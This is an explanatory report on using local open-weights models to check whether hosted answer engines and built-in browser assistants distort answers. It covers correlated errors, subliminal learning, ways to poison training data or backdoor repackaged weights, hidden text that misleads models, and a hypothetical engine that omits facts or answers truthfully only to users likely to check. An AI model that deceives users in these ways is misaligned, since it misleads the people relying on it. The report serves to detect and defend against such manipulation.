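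The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for cybersecurity. But Moonshot reports that its Kimi K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. BrowseComp tests web research, which is closer to what an answer engine does.

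Public benchmarks probably understate the gap between open-weights and closed models. Epoch AI notes that open-weights models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that no single set of benchmarks can track the gap over several years, since each test suits the models of its own time. Epoch AI also points out that closed labs don't always release their best models. This matters for measuring technical progress, but not for checking an answer engine, which runs on a released model.

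Epoch AI's August 2025 study found a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming graphics card. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index, about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on which replies people prefer. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

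That study is 16 months old, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a newer comparison by hardware. In September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, the best that fits on one server was ten behind, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 behind. Most of the gap for home users therefore comes from their hardware, not from companies keeping their weights private.

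A model that lags by a year should still be able to read a regulator's decision and find the fine in it. The lag is likely to matter more when the model answers from memory, especially about something obscure, because a small model has less room to store facts.

### What frozen weights are good for

A local model downloaded in March can't contain a manipulation devised in April. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT tomorrow to leave out fines against a certain company, the copy on a user's disk would stay the same. The local model also has no account history that could indicate whether the user is likely to check its answers, though the wording of a question still might.

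A saved local model's weights don't change, so a user can also repeat a test on it. Language models choose words partly at random, but many programs let the user turn this off, and the same question then almost always gets the same reply on the same machine. Hosted models vary from run to run and their owners update them, so a user who sees a new answer from ChatGPT can't easily tell why it changed. With the local model as a fixed comparison, someone could ask both models the same 200 questions about companies and medicines each month and look for subjects on which only the hosted model's answers have changed. Most of these changes would come from ordinary updates, but the comparison would identify subjects to investigate.

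The user has to make sure that the model is local. Ollama also offers models that run on its own servers, so using Ollama doesn't guarantee this. A simple test is to disconnect the computer from the internet and see whether the model still answers a question.

The downloaded file may not come directly from the model's developer. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups now quantize and redistribute many models, and that they determine much of what ordinary users can run. A checksum can show that two people have the same file, but not whether whoever prepared it changed the weights. A saved model also keeps any errors and biases it already had, including those it shares with hosted models.

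People who want a stronger model than their computer can run could use Kimi K3 through a company that hosts it. That company could alter the model or its instructions at any time. But because the weights are public, several companies can host the same model, and a user can ask two of them the same question. If only one host's version keeps leaving out a fact, such as a fine, that host is probably at fault. The owner of a closed model decides which companies may host it, so users have fewer independent hosts to compare.

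### What a frozen model has missed

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, usually some months before its release. If the cutoff was in late 2025, the data won't include a fine that a regulator imposed on an internet provider in March 2026. Asked about the provider, the model might reply that its information is too old, or that the provider has a clean record. The second reply would seem to confirm the answer of an engine that was hiding the fine. The user's copy of the file doesn't change, which protects the model from tampering but also means that it falls further out of date the longer the user keeps it.

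The usual remedy is to give the model documents to read. A program on the user's computer picks out the relevant passages, as an answer engine does, but the user chooses the documents, such as an offline copy of Wikipedia, a folder of saved newspaper articles or the regulator's decisions for the past year. The model then doesn't have to remember the facts, though it still needs to understand the text.

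Stored documents also go out of date, and the program may pick the wrong passages, in which case the model answers as if the right ones didn't exist. Giving the model the whole document avoids this second problem if the document is short. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weights DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A home computer couldn't attempt that test in the usual way, since a million tokens would take up more than 800 GB at the rate Epoch AI assumed, but reading one regulator's decision is a much more realistic task.

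The model can also read current web pages. If it finds them through a search engine, the search company sees the queries, and the hosted answer engine may use the same index. A user who knows the regulator's web address can avoid the search company by giving the address to the program. Pages planted to mislead answer engines can also mislead a local model, including through hidden text written for language models.

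### How often a disagreement means manipulation

The user, or a program running in the background, could put each question to both the answer engine and a local model, and look more closely when their answers disagree. A background program would help even people who never become suspicious enough to check, though most of its warnings would probably be false alarms.

Suppose an answer engine manipulates 1% of its answers. The local model disagrees with 80% of the manipulated answers and, because it is smaller and out of date, with 20% of the honest ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real engine. Out of 10,000 answers, the local model would disagree with 80 of the 100 manipulated ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 80 of the 2,060 answers it disagrees with, or about 4%, would be manipulated.

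In general, if m is the share of answers that are manipulated, d the share of manipulated answers that cause a disagreement and h the share of honest answers that do, then:

share of alarms that are real = m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × h)

In this example, an alarm raises the chance of manipulation from 1% to 4%, which is a reason to check an important answer but not to accuse anyone. A user who spent five minutes checking each alarm would need more than two hours, on average, to find one manipulated answer. Agreement lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.25%, which is mildly reassuring.

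The alarm is almost useless for recent events. If the local model disagreed with 60% of honest answers about this month's news because of its training cutoff, only 1.3% of alarms would point to a manipulated answer, barely more than the 1% of all answers that were manipulated.

The most effective improvement is to ask questions on which honest answers are less likely to differ. Honest answers to "Is this provider reliable?" may differ because one focuses on outages and another on speeds. "Has the regulator ever fined this provider?" has a definite answer, and people can ask it about any company without already suspecting a fine.

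It also helps to ask the local model for evidence. The user can give it the regulator's decisions and count a disagreement only if the model quotes a sentence that contradicts the hosted answer or shows what that answer left out. The model may invent a quotation, but a text search will show whether the words are in the document. Some manipulated answers will go undetected because the documents don't cover the subject, so the table below assumes this method catches fewer of them. The table's rates are also invented.

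| Method | Manipulated answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Alarms per 10,000 answers | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad question | 80% | 20% | 2,060 | 4% |
| Narrow question | 80% | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| Narrow question and a quotation | 60% | 1% | 159 | 38% |

Someone who asks 20 questions a day would get about four alarms a day with the broad questions, and would probably soon ignore them. Narrow questions that require a quotation would produce one alarm every three days. They would miss 40 of the 100 manipulated answers instead of 20, but a user is much more likely to act on a rare alarm that includes a sentence to look up.

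Repeating the broad question to the local model would help little, because a model that was not trained on a fact will lack it every time.

A warning from an outside tester makes a local model's alarms far more useful. If journalists reported that the engine was distorting answers about internet providers, a user might reasonably estimate that 20% of its answers on that subject were manipulated. Half of the alarms from broad questions would then be real, even with the same local model. Local models are therefore better for following up a suspicion about a particular subject than for monitoring everything an engine produces.

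An alarm also doesn't show which model is right. To settle that, the user still has to read the regulator's own decision.

### How many people run local models

Few people seem to use local models, although nobody appears to have counted how many of the general public do. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026) puts the number of developers it serves at 8.9 million. That includes people who use its cloud service, and many of them presumably write software with these models rather than check facts. Even if all 8.9 million checked answers on their own machines, they would equal only about 1% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

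Surveys of developers give much higher figures, but those cover any use of open models, not just local use. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Many of the open models run on a company's servers, so the 79% is weak evidence of local use, and people who build AI applications are far from representative of the public.

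Even among developers, 27% in the same survey complained of high computing costs for open models, 23% of difficulty deploying or hosting them, and 17% of inadequate performance. Running a small model for personal use is much simpler, and Ollama needs only a single command. But a user who wants the model to read the regulator's decisions has to set that up as well, and the people most willing to do so are probably those who already check their answers.

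## Errors and biases that local models share with hosted ones

A local model is a useful check on an answer engine only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Companies train language models in similar ways and on much of the same web text, so models from different companies may well give the same wrong answer to a question. That would raise the shared-error rate, c, the chance that the second model repeats the first one's distortion.

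### How often models make the same mistake

Overall agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them even if their errors are unrelated. Researchers therefore often look only at the questions both models got wrong, and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. If that share is a, and w is the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is, then for ordinary mistakes:

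c = w × a

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

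When two models both answered a question wrong, sharing a developer raised the chance that they gave the same answer by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a basic architecture raised it by 8 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies that if two models from different companies were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both erred. Some models may also be related in ways that aren't public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

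A more accurate local model isn't necessarily a worse check, even if its mistakes match the engine's more often, because it makes fewer of them. Suppose a weak model misses 80% of the questions that the engine got wrong and repeats the engine's answer on half of those. It then repeats 40% of the engine's errors, so c is 0.40. A stronger model that misses only 50% of the questions but repeats the engine's answer on 74% of those has a c of 0.37.

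Shared errors can be even more common in a specialized subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If this figure is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be high even by chance on questions that only one or two models missed. But the majority vote also suggests that the models shared many errors. It was right on 84.3% of questions, whereas the majority vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy (about 75%) would have been right on at least 98% if their errors had been independent.

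Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped someone who had picked a model at random. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, so Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a user could not have known which one.

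Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of shared errors because they measured overall agreement, and strong models agree when they are right.

Forecast errors can also be compared by size, since a probability can be wrong by a little or a lot. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the estimate minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. If the errors of n sources have correlation ρ with each other, averaging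 the sources is about as useful as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models is therefore equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent models.

Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters sensibly give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 0.9 without sharing any bias. The models were also old by 2026. The 0.77 figure therefore can't be used directly as c.

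Switching to a different model family helps less than one might expect. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. By the same formula, three answers would be worth 1.27, 1.47 and 1.55 independent ones, respectively. In a small test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that family alone did not consistently predict whether models err differently.

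With a between 0.42 and 0.87, and assuming that the local model misses 70% of the questions the engine missed, c for honest mistakes is roughly between 0.3 and 0.6. The tests behind this estimate used multiple-choice questions and mostly had models answer from memory, so the rate could be different for an engine that searches the web.

### How a deliberate slant could spread

All of these studies measure unintentional errors, which models share because they learned from similar material. A deliberate slant in one company's engine can't have spread to a model that another company finished training before the slant began. If that model's training data covered the fact the engine leaves out, c for this distortion would be close to zero.

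This makes a considerable difference to someone who already has a local model. With the other values from the first illustration, the chance of a correction is about 1 in 17 if c is 0.45 and about 1 in 10 if c is 0.05.

A slant could reach a local model in four ways:

- **Distillation.** Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who trains on ChatGPT's answers about internet providers would copy any slant in them.
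- **Text on the web.** People publish an engine's answers as articles, and other companies collect those articles as training data.
- **Poisoned training data.** Someone plants text for crawlers to collect, hoping to influence every model trained on it. The text might also create a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently only when a certain word or phrase appears.
- **Altered files.** Whoever repackages a model for home computers could train it a little further before uploading it, so that it avoids one company's fines but otherwise behaves normally.

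Some evidence suggests that one source can influence several companies' models through the web. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers found more than three million documents linked to Chinese state-controlled media in CulturaX, a public training dataset. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reproduced distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. After the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news items, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

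Training a model further on a concentrated set of articles probably affects it more than scattering the same articles through a huge dataset. But the commercial models also gave answers more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. For the four models Osmonbekov lists, the Chinese answer was more favorable 69% to 88% of the time. Someone who asked both ChatGPT and Claude about Chinese politics in Chinese could therefore mistake a shared slant for independent confirmation. Nobody has shown that Beijing set out to influence these models.

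### Subliminal learning

When developers distill a model, deleting every answer on a subject may not be enough to keep out a slant on it. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's outputs even when those outputs appear unrelated to it. They called this effect subliminal learning.

The basic experiment has four steps:

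1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue thousands of short number sequences, and discard any reply containing something other than numbers.
3. They train a student on the remaining numbers, starting from the same base model as the teacher. A control student learns from numbers written by a model without the instruction.
4. They ask both students to name their favorite animal. The first student names owls much more often.

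The effect occurs because training adjusts the same internal parameters that produced the teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student starts from the teacher's base model, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's (explained in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026). Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that the student learns an internal direction that pushes its answers toward the trait (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). That direction is partly specific to each model, which helps explain why traits pass less readily between different models.

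Several groups have since reproduced the effect. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed it for animals and extended it to actors and politicians. A student built on Qwen mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies after training on numbers from a teacher that favored him, compared with 0.06% for the control. Preferences for politicians generally transferred more strongly than those for animals. The effect reversed for some traits, with students becoming less likely to name an animal the teacher favored.

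One model, Ministral 8B from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any kind of trait. Some models may be resistant, or Ministral may just need different training settings. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the settings have a large effect. When they trained all of a Qwen student's parameters on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats as its favorite 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small set of added parameters, it did so 87% of the time. With suitable settings, they also transferred a preference for kangaroos, which Cloud and colleagues had failed to do with a similar model.

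This result is awkward for hobbyists, because training a small set of added parameters is the inexpensive way to customize a model. It might also seem safer, since it leaves the original parameters unchanged.

### Transfer between different base models

An answer engine and a local model from another company normally have different base models. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model picked up a teacher model's traits from numbers the teacher generated only when the two had the same base model or closely related ones. Later experiments found exceptions, though the effect was usually much weaker. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none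 in 1,000 before training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small research models and counted how often a student acquired a stronger preference than every control student had. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those runs. When the two had different architectures, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. They often trained the students for so long that their general language ability suffered, so transfer in practice could be smaller.

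The researchers found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and when the researchers removed the names in one such test, almost none of the preference transferred from a smaller model to a larger one. An outsider copying a closed answer engine usually sees only its text, so the weaker results from numbers are a better guide to that case.

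A teacher model's ordinary sentences can convey more to a student model than its numbers do. In experiments with a teacher that favored Catholicism, students built on other base models picked up the preference even after filters had removed every obvious reference to the religion. Feng and colleagues found that about one reply in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they filtered more strictly, one student named Catholicism about half as often. Some apparent subliminal learning therefore comes from hints that the filter missed, which a student with any base model can learn from.

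Skills and backdoors seem harder to pass on than preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by up to 32.5 points when it shared the teacher's base model, while a student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. They also passed on a backdoor that made the student reply in French to questions containing a woman's name, but they used the teacher's next-word probabilities to do so. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students trained only on text hardly ever picked up a backdoor that made the teacher refuse questions containing a trigger.

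### Political censorship in Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weights models are Chinese, and Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content in the AI services they offer to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and BaiChuan 60%, while the American models refused at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology in the Chinese models does not fully explain it.

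False and evasive answers are worse than refusals, which at least show users that they need to look elsewhere. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.

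Running a Chinese model at home avoids any filter on the company's website, but not restrictions the model learned in training. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) calls these restrictions "local censorship" and investigates them in DeepSeek's R1.

The language of a political question makes a large difference to a model's answer. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by directing the user to official channels. Counting only outright refusals would miss these deflections.

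American open-weights models have political restrictions too. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested protest flyer about Donald Trump but none about Xi Jinping or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. These refusals show that a model's restrictions don't always match its country of origin, though declining to write a flyer is different from getting a fact wrong.

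Distillation is one way to use a Chinese model's skills without its censorship. CTGT, an American company that sells distilled models, trained a student model on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to finance questions. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model found no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student described "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of questions. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, writes that the student's political answers stayed like those of its American base model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

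This fits the evidence that traits seldom pass between different base models through unrelated text. But the result comes from a single pair of models, and CTGT avoided the censorship rather than removing it from DeepSeek's weights. A student model trained on DeepSeek's answers about Xinjiang, or built on a DeepSeek base, might have inherited the censorship.

Egan and colleagues have developed a way to remove an inherited trait without knowing in advance what it is. They train copies of one base model on data from the same teacher model, using a different kind of task for each copy. The copies learn different skills, but the hidden trait changes every copy in much the same way, so the most consistent change is probably the trait. The researchers exaggerate that change to see what it does, then remove it. The method removed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance. However, it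 requires training several models, so developers are more likely to use it than people checking a single answer.

A Chinese model's censorship of Chinese politics hardly affects its value as a check on what ChatGPT says about an American internet provider. The difference in origin may even help. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's region of origin influences how it rates political figures, so models from two regions are less likely to share a political slant.

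### Choosing a second model

How much a second model helps depends on what went wrong with the first. These values of c are rough guesses based on the studies above, for a local model with a different base from the engine's:

| What distorted the engine's answer | Rough value of c |
|---|---|
| An honest mistake | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| An instruction the operator added after the local model's training | Near 0, if the model knows the fact |
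| A hidden trait that both inherited from one teacher's unrelated text | Below 0.1 |
| Planted pages that both models learned from | Possibly above 0.5 |

Choosing a model with a different base is the most useful step against a deliberate slant. In Feng and colleagues' test, it reduced the transfer of a hidden preference from more than half of answers to a few percent. It helps much less with unintentional errors, lowering the error correlation only from 0.52 to 0.47 in *LLMs as a Jury*. Users can check the download page for the base model, since a model with an American name may be a modified Qwen. A model's past disagreements with the engine may be a better guide than its name. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned to combine 15 models' predictions gave more weight to models with unusual errors, whether or not those models were individually accurate.

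An older model gives almost complete protection against changes an operator makes after the model's training ended. The download date doesn't matter, because a model downloaded today may have learned from pages planted last year. Being older doesn't make a model less prone to unintentional errors, so it makes sense to keep a newer one as well.

Verifying a checksum protects only against altered files, and the developer's checksum won't match a version that someone else has compressed for home computers. The user then has to trust that person, download a compressed version from the developer, or compress the original themselves.

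When training data is published, outsiders can find planted or slanted text in it. The *Nature* researchers could search CulturaX for Chinese state media, but they could not run the same training-data experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Few users will search billions of pages, so most benefit only if someone else does and publishes the results. Publishing them doesn't lower c until someone acts on the findings.

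In the tests above, asking Chinese models about Chinese politics in English rather than Chinese would have avoided most of the deflection and about three-quarters of the matches with party talking points. A model developed outside China would be an even better choice for these questions.

Adding a third or fourth model helps less than giving one model a reliable source. For legal questions, Manrique and colleagues similarly expect more from better models and authoritative documents than from a vote among models.

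## AI assistants built into browsers and operating systems

Apple, Google and Microsoft now build assistants into their browsers and operating systems that can read much of what is on the user's screen and answer questions about it. This can include a local model's replies, search results, newspaper articles and messages from friends. If one of these assistants were compromised, someone could reach a reliable source safely and still get a distorted account of it from the assistant.

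### From the server to the screen

Suppose a customer wants to read the regulator's decision to fine their internet provider. Six things happen between typing the address and reading an assistant's summary:

1. The browser looks up the numerical address of the regulator's server in the domain name system, which works like a phone book for the internet.
2. It contacts the server, checks a certificate showing that the server belongs to that web address, and agrees on secret keys with it.
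3. The server encrypts the page and sends it in small packets, which the customer's internet provider and other networks pass along.
4. The browser decrypts the packets and puts the page back together.
5. It displays the page.
6. The assistant takes the text from the browser or the screen, gives it to a language model along with the customer's question, and displays the reply.

In this example, the company with a motive to hide the fine also carries the packets. It can usually tell which website the customer is visiting, and it could block the site. But encryption prevents it from reading the page, and the browser would reject the packets if the company altered them to cut the paragraph about the fine. That protection ends at the fourth step, because the browser has to decrypt the page to display it, and the assistant then receives the same readable text.

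Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, can search a friend's messages even if they are end-to-end encrypted, because the encryption only keeps them unreadable until the user's phone decrypts them for display. On a Mac, users can also control-click text on the screen, including a local model's reply, to ask Siri about it. The iPhone's camera now has a Siri mode that answers questions about whatever is in front of it, including printed pages.

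Browser makers have always had access to the decrypted page, and twenty years ago any of them could have deleted a paragraph about a fine. But anyone who opened the page in another browser would have seen the difference, and there would have been no innocent explanation. An omission from an assistant's summary is much easier to excuse, because readers expect a summary to be shorter than the page and a missing fact looks like ordinary condensing.

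An assistant can also undo the benefit of checking several sources. Two independent websites with a shared-error rate, c, of 30% both repeat a distortion only 9% of the time. But suppose the customer relies on the assistant's summaries on half of such occasions, and on a fifth of those the assistant distorts whatever it summarizes on the subject. The chance that the assistant spoils the whole check, v, is then 10% (0.5 × 0.2). With n websites, the chance that the customer never sees the truth is:

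v + (1 − v) × cⁿ

For two websites this gives about 18%, twice the original figure. For ten websites it is still 10%, because adding sources can't bring the result below v. The only way to reduce v is to read the pages directly or use a different assistant.

### How far an assistant can come between reader and page

Some assistants leave the page in full view, while others make the reader unlikely to open it. The table starts with those that interfere least.

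| What the assistant does | What the reader has to do to see the source | Nearest products in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a summary beside the page | Look back at the page | Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge |
| Shows a summary first | Scroll down or tap | Apple's notification summaries, Google's AI Overviews |
| Answers a query that would have produced links | Search again somewhere else | Siri AI in Spotlight, AI Mode in Chrome's address bar |
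| Visits pages on the user's behalf | Find out which pages it used and open them | Chrome's auto browse, ChatGPT's cloud browser |
| Replaces text on the page | Open the original version | Automatic translation, custom Safari extensions |

A summary shown beside the page is the easiest to check because the source is already open. But people who ask for one usually want to avoid reading the whole page, so they may check only the parts the summary mentions.

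Companies have been cautious about redirecting queries to AI. Google's *Chrome: The browser you love, reimagined with AI* announced that people could ask AI Mode questions from the address bar, as an option alongside ordinary search. In June 2026 a test version of Chrome had an experimental setting that sent every search typed there to AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Chrome Won't Set AI Mode The Default Search Experience* (2026) reports that Rajan Patel, a Google vice-president, called this an error and said the company had no plans to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches. The setting worked, so Google could switch quickly if its plans changed. Typing a full web address would presumably still open the site directly.

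Microsoft tested an experimental mode of its Edge browser whose home page had a single box that routed each request to "search, chat, or web navigation". The software, not the user, determined whether a question produced links or an AI answer. Microsoft has since retired that mode, but its *New in Edge for Business* (2026) describes a new tab page for workplaces that also combines chat and search in one box.

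Users see the least of how an answer was produced when they rely on agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks over several steps. If a customer asks an agent to compare five internet providers, it might open thirty pages and return a short list. The customer could probably find out which pages it opened, but the feature is attractive because they don't have to. The list could omit a regulator's fine against one provider because the agent never opened the regulator's site or because it read the decision and left it out, and the customer couldn't tell which from the list.

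Replaced text is the hardest to notice because it appears in the publisher's own layout. Browsers have replaced text for years when translating foreign pages, and a reader who doesn't know the language can't check the result. Apple has now added a more flexible version to Safari. iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Apple's description of a feature that builds an extension from a user's request, to adjust their "view of a website's content or formatting". It could hide advertisements or enlarge the text, for example. The feature is far from censorship because the user chooses the change, but it shows that an ordinary browser can now generate software that edits what its user reads. None of the big three companies seems to have released a feature that rewrites ordinary web pages unasked.

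### Siri AI and the Google models behind it

Apple released Siri AI as a beta on September 14, 2026. Gizmodo's *Here's when you can finally download iOS 27 and Siri AI* reports that it was in English only at first, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish expected in October. On iPads and Macs it is part of Spotlight, the search box for files and apps, so a question typed there can bring up an AI answer without the user opening a browser. On iPhones, users can open it by swiping down from the top of the screen or holding the side button. Apple (2026) says that Siri AI can use the web to answer questions on "virtually any topic" and can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen.

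Siri AI depends partly on Google. In January, Google and Apple jointly announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). In June, Apple (2026) described the finished models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple used Gemini models in training them, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

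Someone who doubts Gemini's answer and asks Siri may therefore be consulting a closely related model. How much that matters depends on the cause of the distortion. If Google instructed the Gemini app to leave out a company's fines, the instruction would not automatically reach Siri, because Apple runs its models on its own devices and on a server system called Private Cloud Compute. But a bias in Gemini's trained parameters could well have carried over to Apple's models. The companies' statements don't make clear whether those models started from Gemini's parameters or learned from its outputs. Starting from Gemini's parameters would be worse, because hidden traits pass between models most readily when the models share a base.

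Apple says that its servers don't store users' personal data or let anyone see it, and that outside experts can verify this. Such an inspection protects privacy, but it wouldn't show whether Siri's answers were accurate, complete and unbiased.

Built-in assistants may also have access to much more information about the person asking than a website does. Siri AI can draw on a user's messages, emails and photos. Google said in January that, for people who opt in, Chrome would remember context from past conversations to tailor its answers. This material would be very useful for a model that gave accurate answers only to people likely to check them. For example, it might detect that the user already had the regulator's website open in another tab. There is no evidence that Siri or Gemini does this. But outside testers would find it even harder to detect than in an ordinary chatbot, because a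 convincing test account would need years of emails and messages.

### Gemini in Chrome

Gemini in Chrome opens in a browser side panel. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, users have to opt in the first time. After that, opening the panel shares the current tab with Gemini by default, and on a computer the user can share up to ten open tabs. A glowing line under a tab shows that Gemini is using it.

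Google made Gemini in Chrome available to more users during 2026. It reached desktop users in the UK in July (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*). In August, Dsilva (2026) announced in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* that it was open to all Android users in the United States. It reached Android phones in India in October, free of charge (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India*).

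Paying subscribers also get auto browse, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Google launched it in the United States in January for the two most expensive subscriptions. On December 3 it extended auto browse to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, two of the more than 160 countries where it sells that plan. *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) describes how a Google vice-president used auto browse to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages.

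Most of Google's examples are chores like this, but some involve choosing what the user sees. Google's *The new era of browsing* shows auto browse filtering apartments and researching the cost of flights and hotels across many dates. Auto browse asks the user to confirm some steps, such as buying something or posting on social media. These safeguards don't cover what it reports, so it can leave out apartments without anyone's approval.

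The agent can also read pages that require a login. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) explain in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Gemini Spark, another of Google's agents, can use Chrome with the user's accounts and saved passwords if the user permits it. A newspaper subscriber could presumably use it to search articles that an ordinary answer engine can't open. This access also means that a paywall no longer guarantees that a person reads the publisher's own words.

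### Copilot in Edge and Windows

Microsoft has moved in different directions with its browser and its operating system. On May 13, Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026) announced that features of its Copilot assistant were now built into Edge on computers and, for the first time, in the mobile app. The company retired Copilot Mode, the separate mode where it had tested many of them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* reports that Copilot can now compare information across a user's open tabs without a dedicated mode. A customer could ask it to compare the regulator's decision with the provider's press release, but would then depend on Copilot to point out where they conflict.

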